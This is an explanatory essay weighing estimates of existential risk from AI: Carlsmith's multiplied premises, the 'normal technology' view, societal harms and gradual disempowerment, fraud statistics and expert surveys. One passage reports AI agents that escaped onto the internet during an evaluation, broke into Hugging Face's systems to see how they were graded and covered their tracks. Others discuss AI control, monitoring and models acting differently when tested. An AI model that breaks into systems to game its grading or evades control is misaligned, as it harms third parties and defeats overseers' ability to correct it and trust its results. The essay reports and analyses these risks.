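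In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith says that he moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away. He had also taken into account that some thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He adds that whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill is little help. That is fair, but disagreement on this premise explains little of the gap between his overall estimate and theirs. Replacing their 40% for the premise with his 95% raises the product of their numbers only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

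### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number much too low. He objected partly to the method, arguing that people hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so each added premise tends to lower the product of the probabilities. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* noted that anyone could list ten trivial conditions for a disaster, and that a modest person who gave each of them 99% would lower the estimate by almost a tenth. Soares left out the incentives premise, merged the last three premises into one, and got 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%.

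Kokotajlo's answers show the same effect in one person's estimates. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Some of the difference may come from routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, and some from the effect that Soares describes.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is a weak test, because he already knew his answer to the longer version and tried to make the two consistent. His better defence is that merging premises can hide the fact that several things must go wrong, so a short argument may push the estimate up just as a long one pushes it down.

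Correlation between the premises causes a related error. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, the premises about alignment, failure and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Conditional probabilities avoid this error, since learning that alignment is hard should raise one's estimate of the later failures. But people have to imagine really having learned it, and few do this thoroughly.

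The chain also leaves out some routes. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes like these. He also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so his 5% is a lower bound on the total existential risk from AI. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk from AI of every kind at 35% to 40%.

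### Ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith was unsure of every probability he multiplied. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also shifted, partly with his mood, between 1% and 10%.

Carlsmith also tried a rough simulation in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws a value for each premise from a range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the spread of results. The spread was somewhat narrower than 1% to 40%, as one would expect, because independent draws rarely all come out low or all high. He warned that the simulation missed some correlations.

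A small version, simple enough to do by hand, keeps four of his premises fixed and varies the other two, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Both were originally 40%, and each now has an even chance of being 10% or 70%, which gives four equally likely results.

| Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 70% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 10% | 2.2% |
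| 70% | 70% | 15.7% |

The mean is still 5.1%, but the median has fallen to 2.2%. More than three quarters of the mean comes from the worst case. If the two premises always rise and fall together, only the top and bottom rows remain, and the mean goes up to 8.0%. A simulation that draws each premise separately would not show that increase.

Someone with these beliefs should give the mean as the probability of catastrophe, because it weights each case by its likelihood. The median of 2.2% describes a typical case, and reading it as good news would be a mistake. Because the probability varies so much between cases, research into whether the worst case is the real one could change the estimate a great deal.

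The same gap appears among the twelve reviewers, whose median estimate is about 2.8% and whose mean is about 17%. Soares and Kokotajlo account for 70% of the sum of the twelve estimates. But the estimates are not equally likely to be right, and a different choice of twelve people would have given a different mean.

### Why neither near certainty nor almost zero

Carlsmith rejects near certainty of catastrophe mainly because people respond to trouble. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and nobody clones humans. AI failures short of disaster might similarly lead to recalls, laws and treaties. He also generally distrusts detailed stories about the future, which usually turn out wrong in ways their authors never considered. Hinton expects countries to cooperate eventually,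 since none wants AI to replace people, but he is unsure whether they will do it in time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If it is self-fulfilling, that is a reason to be careful about spreading it, but not evidence that it is false. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. His hope is more specific than Amodei's but also more fragile, because people would have to trust those systems before anyone had solved the problem.

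Hinton calls an estimate as low as 1% silly because humanity has never dealt with a technology that might soon be more intelligent than people. The lack of a precedent is a good reason not to be confident of safety, but it doesn't by itself favour 10% over 1%.

Carlsmith's calculation is also less useful against very low estimates than against very high ones. Halving all six of his probabilities lowers the product to 0.08%, while halving his doubt about each premise, so that 40% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 90%, raises it only to 29%. A low product therefore needs a supporting reason, preferably one that shows a particular premise to be weak. The best candidate for a weak premise is the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ eightfold.

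## The view that AI is dangerous only in the way other technologies are

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a very capable AI system would also be a very powerful one. They call even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal", because people and institutions shape what such technologies do to the world, usually over decades. They think AI should follow the same pattern unless someone produces specific evidence that it won't.

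If this view is right, AI will change the economy slowly. Ordinary defences such as mail filters, software patches and controls on dangerous materials will limit the harm from most misuse. Accidents will happen, but early enough and on a small enough scale that companies and governments can fix the causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe and doubt that such a number would mean much. They describe what they consider the median outcome. Someone could agree with them about that outcome and still share Hinton's 10% estimate, because a median is little guide to the worst tenth of the possibilities.

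### From invention to use

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing steps that people lump together as "AI progress." Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
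| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with working professionals | Products are less reliable than test scores suggest |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Firms must reorganize, and laws and norms must change |

Methods can improve very quickly while the later stages barely progress. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

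Products take longer to develop when their errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put unreliable cars on the roads.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because factory owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas an AI agent can use the same screens, files and websites as the person it assists. It might even help reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) partly answers this objection by arguing that the slowest parts of a job are often ones that better software cannot speed up. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century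 technology, even though the disadvantages of delaying an upgrade are obvious.

### How people are taking it up

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s, so it shows no economic transformation four years after ChatGPT appeared.

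Narayanan's slides help to explain why. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. He estimated that this use would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both figures imply that an hour's work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. The usage figures are more than a year old and largely predate agents that can work for hours without help.

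National statistics can also obscure a dramatic change in a single industry. If an industry that accounts for 2% of output doubled its productivity over four years, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual national growth.

Science is a more informative case. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to come up with ideas, so work piled up at the testing stage, which is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe. These numbers are the scientists' own impressions, though, and two of the study's three sponsors sell AI. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every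 day, so the survey supports the claim that other obstacles limit the benefits of AI better than the claim that people are slow to adopt it.

Uptake has been fastest in software and inside the AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that its attendees were the first to face the question of how to adapt. The framework can explain this, because programmers can test code within seconds, need no regulator's permission and build their own tools. But fast uptake here matters more to the danger than the sector's share of the economy suggests, because these people build the next models. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly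 because AI was helping with the research.

### Ability and power

Slow adoption would not by itself make a superintelligence safe, so Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the difference between capability, meaning what a system can do when asked, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and organization have given them the power to change the planet's climate. On this view, an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own, and Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between people and chimpanzees is misleading.

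In the usual account of an AI catastrophe, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, then use it against people. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can prevent systems from gaining power, and that avoiding catastrophe therefore depends entirely on giving them the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing this gain in power, by restricting what a system can access, monitoring what it does and keeping the means to stop it.

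They also expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where fast calculation lets machines far outperform people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Mathematics now looks much like chess in this respect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

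For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the words may be identical. A mail filter or a bank has a better chance of catching the fraud, since it has information about where the message came from or where the money is going. Giving the model enough personal information to judge each user's intentions would violate a basic rule of computer security, that no program should have more access than it needs. They therefore consider alignment training useful for reducing harmful outputs and slowing down casual offenders, but not as the main protection.

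The weak point of this view is that an AI agent does not need to seize power, because companies give agents passwords, money and authority. They do so because an agent with more access is more useful, and a cautious company may lose business to a careless one. Restricting access works only if the people in charge keep choosing to restrict it, even when that puts them at a disadvantage.

### Attackers and agents that need nobody's permission

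The most serious reply to the argument from slow adoption is that people who use AI to cause harm, and AI agents acting on their own, don't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can use AI to break into its network before then. The journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that its effects on jobs have been slow but was far more worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangers that even developers fail to foresee. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that people can control it without aligning it.

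Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow adoption of a technology need not delay attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption. It depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs to expose flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anybody can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

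The history they cite is less reassuring than their conclusion. They acknowledge that attackers gained the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now. Protecting them would take money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and they write that the US government is bad at all of this. So the prediction that ordinary defences will limit misuse holds only if somebody builds them in time.

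The cyberattack on Hugging Face tested the claim about control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The agents were still under evaluation, and OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions.

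Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development, trusted companies too readily to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They now describe controlling agents as an unsolved problem that needs investment. But they maintain that known methods would have prevented this attack. They also say the episode fits their expectation of small, visible failures, because the agents were far from causing serious harm, covered their tracks badly, and provoked a fierce public reaction.

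That is a reasonable reading of this incident, but it supports the general claim only weakly. Agents that hide badly are more likely to be caught, so the clumsiness of those that were caught is poor evidence about any that hide well. Outrage alone is also not enough to correct the problem. It would be strong evidence for the normal-technology view if the companies changed how they run their tests and similar break-ins stopped while the agents became more able.

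### Runaway self-improvement

The largest threat to the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argued that the framework would survive this because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, though it conceded in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeded. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The "unless and until" condition makes the framework easier to defend, but less useful for answering people who think self-improvement could soon lead to superintelligence.

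Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, gives the more direct argument against runaway self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He questions whether improvements would keep accelerating, since good ideas become harder to find in most fields. He cites research finding that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

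A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, every doubling makes research twice as fast, and each doubling needs k times as much work as the one before. The nth doubling then takes

(k/2)^(n − 1) years.

If k is 3, the doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows down. If k is 1.5, they take 1 year, 0.75, 0.56 and so on, and the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. In the chip example, the work grew 18-fold over roughly 20 doublings, so k is about 1.15. Ideas got harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent a runaway in this model.

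Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. The model assumes that every part of research speeds up together. If a fifth of the work is experiments that AI cannot speed up, research can never go more than five times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. The scientists' growing backlogs suggest that such bottlenecks occur in practice, although they may slow AI research less than biology, because AI experiments run on computers.

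### Very low estimates

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, ranks the danger far below that of nuclear war. His main reason is that people design AI and can decline to build or deploy versions that don't work safely, so it won't simply emerge and turn dangerous like a natural phenomenon. He compares it to the jet engine, which could fail in thousands of ways until engineers made it extremely reliable, before airlines used it widely. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that developers can build AI whose objectives include firm limits on what it does.

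LeCun's ranking is sensible for today's models, since nuclear weapons already exist in the thousands and have no purpose except destruction. His comparison with jet engines is less persuasive for future models. Engineers could test an engine to destruction on the ground and examine the pieces, and they didn't have to worry that it would behave differently because it was being tested, as a future model might. LeCun has also long held that language models don't understand the physical world or plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. That may still be true, but their recent progress in mathematics and long software tasks makes it a poor reason to expect a long delay before AI reaches that level.

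Thorstad's tiny estimate for Carlsmith's argument comes mostly from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each, his other numbers would give about 0.7%. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith supports only the modest claim that some power is useful for many aims, but needs the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power until humanity had none. This objection exposes a real gap in the argument, but it does not justify near-certainty that alignment will be manageable, particularly now that agents have broken into another company's computers to get a better grade.

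He has a separate objection to the importance people attach to large estimates. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is one in six every century, the expected value of the future is five centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk completely would raise it to six, and the gain would be one century at any other constant level of risk too. So a person who expects high risk to continue indefinitely cannot also claim that surviving this century secures an enormous future. The usual reply is that the risk will fall sharply once humanity has learned to handle AI. Ord expects this, but Thorstad asks for better evidence. His objection does not affect the estimated danger to people alive now.

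## The view that the main danger is to society, with or without extinction

Many people who worry mainly about societal harm measure the threat by harms that are already happening, such as fraud, fake sexual images and discrimination, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Others think many small harms could add up to a permanent loss, which would make societal harm a route to existential catastrophe.

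### Harm that is already happening

Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that AI is already doing serious damage in war, health care and education. Exaggerated claims about its abilities encourage armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and people who don't know the technology well tend to accept even its wrong answers. On this account, the danger comes from weak systems that people trust too much. Better models would reduce it, unless trust in them grew faster than their reliability.

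Other harms depend on AI doing what somebody wants. Shendruk describes a man who blackmailed a relative with AI-generated sexual images of her. She also describes how Amazon's recommendation algorithm, though nobody intended harm, offered poison to people who then used it to kill themselves. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds biased systems that entrench inequality, and mass surveillance. Surveillance can do damage even when nobody is watching, because people who think they might be watched censor themselves.

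This position needs no forecast, because AI has already harmed people. But past harm is a poor guide to the most harm AI could do. The amount that criminals stole with AI in 2025 shows little about whether people could control a far more capable system in 2030. Some critics avoid this problem by making arguments that don't depend on how much harm AI has done so far. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to private companies having so much power over the human future, whether or not AI causes extinction.

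### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The complaint about distraction goes back to at least 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated it two days after Coxon's resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argued that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made the real risks worse, though he valued Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think.

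In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour goes further and treats the warnings as advertising, on the grounds that a product that could end the world must be extremely powerful and so worth an enormous investment. This is a good reason to discount warnings from people who are raising money, but it applies less well to Coxon, who left the industry, or to Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risk. A motive to exaggerate the danger also isn't evidence that the danger is small.

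*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the complaint into several supposed effects of extinction talk, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. For each, it considers whether the talk caused the effect and whether the effect distracts from present harm. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it could have both attracted the money and raised the fears. The complaint is stronger against executives who resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves.

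The effect on public opinion is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to read either no headlines or five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

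The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines.

| Experiment, 2024 | AI's capability to cause them | Their likelihood | Their impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 Americans | +0.18 (scale of 1–5) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
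| May, 3,000 Americans and Britons | Not measured | +0.36 (1–10) | −0.42 (1–10) |
| June, 4,800 Americans | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

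These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people indifferent to present harm. They are weaker evidence about governments and funders, who, unlike survey respondents, have to choose which dangers to address with limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. Testing that claim would mean following budgets, hearings and laws over several years.

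### Counting incidents

Judging the threat by present harm requires measuring that harm. The best-known attempt is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports. It accepts any alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system, whether to people, property or the environment. Its editors gather news coverage, mostly from public submissions, and merge all reports of the same event into one entry.

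Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some of the harm, and only some of their stories reach the database. If they covered 1% of incidents one year and 2% the next, the number of entries would double even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Some kinds of harm may hardly appear at all. When a biased program rejects a job applicant, for example, the applicant will seldom find out why, so journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

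The total also counts an incident that hurt one person the same as one that hurt thousands. Editors often cannot correct for this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. As a measure of harm from language models, the total is too broad as well as incomplete, because it includes incidents involving self-driving cars and shopping recommendations.

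The types of incidents are more informative than the total number. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by type, attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025 to malicious actors. More than three quarters of the malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This suggests misuse is a growing part of the problem, though incidents such as fake videos of politicians are also especially likely to make the news.

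### Counting money

The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These losses were roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime.

The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. One likely reason is that victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and they may not notice a good imitation of a relative's voice. But some of these scams would have succeeded without AI, so the losses don't measure how much harm AI added. They also leave out harm that isn't financial, such as what fake sexual images do to the people they depict.

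Most victims of online scams and crimes never complain to the FBI. To account for this, the Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, and that they lost $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures. The AI fraud estimate is sound only if people report AI scams about as often as other scams.

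Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, show how much such assumptions matter. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If they reported only a tenth of what they lost, and losses in other countries are proportional to the size of the economy, worldwide losses were

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion.

If victims reported 90% of their losses, the estimate falls to about $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer an estimate of about $500 billion a year, based on victim surveys and security spending, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards, but the figures are too uncertain for anyone to detect an increase of that size.

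The FBI's totals are consistent enough to forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel surveyed in May and June forecast them under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with a simple continuation of the growth from 2022 to 2025.

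| Losses reported to the FBI, in billions of dollars | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Growth of 2022–2025 continues | 27 | 43 | 87 |

The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But both forecasts are below the past trend, which is surprising if criminals could use software as able as the best human con artist. The experts may expect banks and police to use the same software effectively, or they may be cautious. With rapid progress, they give a one-in-four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more, slightly above the trend.

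### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society, a danger that none of these totals would show. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. AI could remove that dependence on people, which would also make their deliberate steering much less effective.

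People earn wages by working and spend them on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Income then goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies make more of what those owners want. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks but collapse before it has taken over all of them, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers will keep their income.

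Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues think that if governments taxed the profits of AI and shared them out, this could move the problem elsewhere. Citizens would rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend money on lobbying and on persuading the public. All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent it.

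The process could end in two ways. People might stay rich but have almost no say in what the economy produces or what the law requires, and this could look like prosperity for a long time. Or they might become poor in a wealthy world because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work, since people who are still needed somewhere can still bargain. The share of national income that goes to workers is a better measure of this than the number of jobs, because somebody who moves from a good job to a worse one still counts as employed. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, and propose tracking it alongside AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that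 AI makes. A fall in the workers' share would not prove that gradual disempowerment had begun, though, because high profits could produce the same fall without AI replacing many workers.

### Power in few hands

By the same reasoning, a few people could use AI that obeys them to gain lasting power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23.5% of experts named the centralization of power among their three greatest concerns for the next five years.

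Even a dictator depends on other people. Citizens pay taxes, so a ruler has reason to keep them productive. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, or can stand aside during a coup, and officials can delay or leak orders. A government would lose these reasons for restraint if it drew most of its revenue from AI companies, used machines to keep order and had software do its paperwork. Better surveillance could also let it break up protests before they grew. A company that supplied all this might gain similar power over the government.

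Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison supports their argument, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Carlsmith's 5% estimate does not include the danger that states become less responsive to their citizens. Better alignment could increase that danger, because a perfectly obedient machine would never refuse an order.

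The usual measure of such a change is an index of democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index scores countries and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. It currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects about two of the ten to be authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

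A 25% chance is high, given that each country would have to fall past the hybrid class. It does not show how much of the danger comes from AI, because working that out would also require the chance of the same outcome with slow progress. The forecast that the number will stay at about two does not give that chance, because it is only a median.

Such an index can also miss voters' loss of power when institutions remain in place. For example, elections might remain free while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain what they meant, and the country could keep a high score long after its voters had stopped deciding much.

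### Damage that builds up until a shock

Kasirzadeh describes a more violent route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" account of existential risk, in which a single event, such as the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence, causes the catastrophe.

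Her example is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into systems everywhere through insecure household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't believe their governments or each other, so nobody can organize a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system in the story is powerful enough to destroy civilization.

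On this view, AI's main contribution to the risk in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula would be to make recovery from a shock less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilization-scale shock of any kind has a 1% chance each year, and that humanity would fail to recover from one such shock in a hundred. The existential risk is then 0.01% a year. If AI weakened society so much that humanity would fail to recover from one shock in five, the risk would rise to 0.2% a year, or about 2% over a decade, even if AI never caused a shock itself.

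The main objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The world recovered from it, partly because those same connections carried vaccines and knowledge. Her hypothesis is more convincing as an account of how AI could contribute to a global catastrophe than of why the catastrophe would be permanent.

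If fraud, disinformation and insecure networks make a final collapse more likely, then reducing them also reduces existential risk. This weakens the idea that present and existential dangers compete for attention. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share what they learn about such harms, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread from one bank to another.

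### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers and voters who expect to lose their influence might similarly organize, strike or change the law while they still can.

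Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance but doubt that it would succeed, because losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to defend the others. Strikes and tax revolts work while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. People would therefore have the most power to stop the process early on, when their losses were still small and the benefits of AI were easiest to see.

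If Jedlička's criticism is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but the future is no safer. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society and major conflict before any such system exists.

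## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Individual estimates of the danger run from almost zero to near certainty, so researchers have collected many of them. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because estimates that are too high offset ones that are too low, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everybody shares.

### How a group arrives at a number

The simplest method is a one-off survey, in which researchers send the same questions to many people, who each answer once without hearing anyone else's reasons. A survey can reach thousands of people, but each may spend only a minute or two on a hard question.

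In a Delphi study, a smaller panel answers the same questions several times, anonymously and with written reasons. Between rounds, the organizers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and members may revise their answers. This lets people correct a misreading or learn from a good argument without deferring to whoever is most senior. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries began in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

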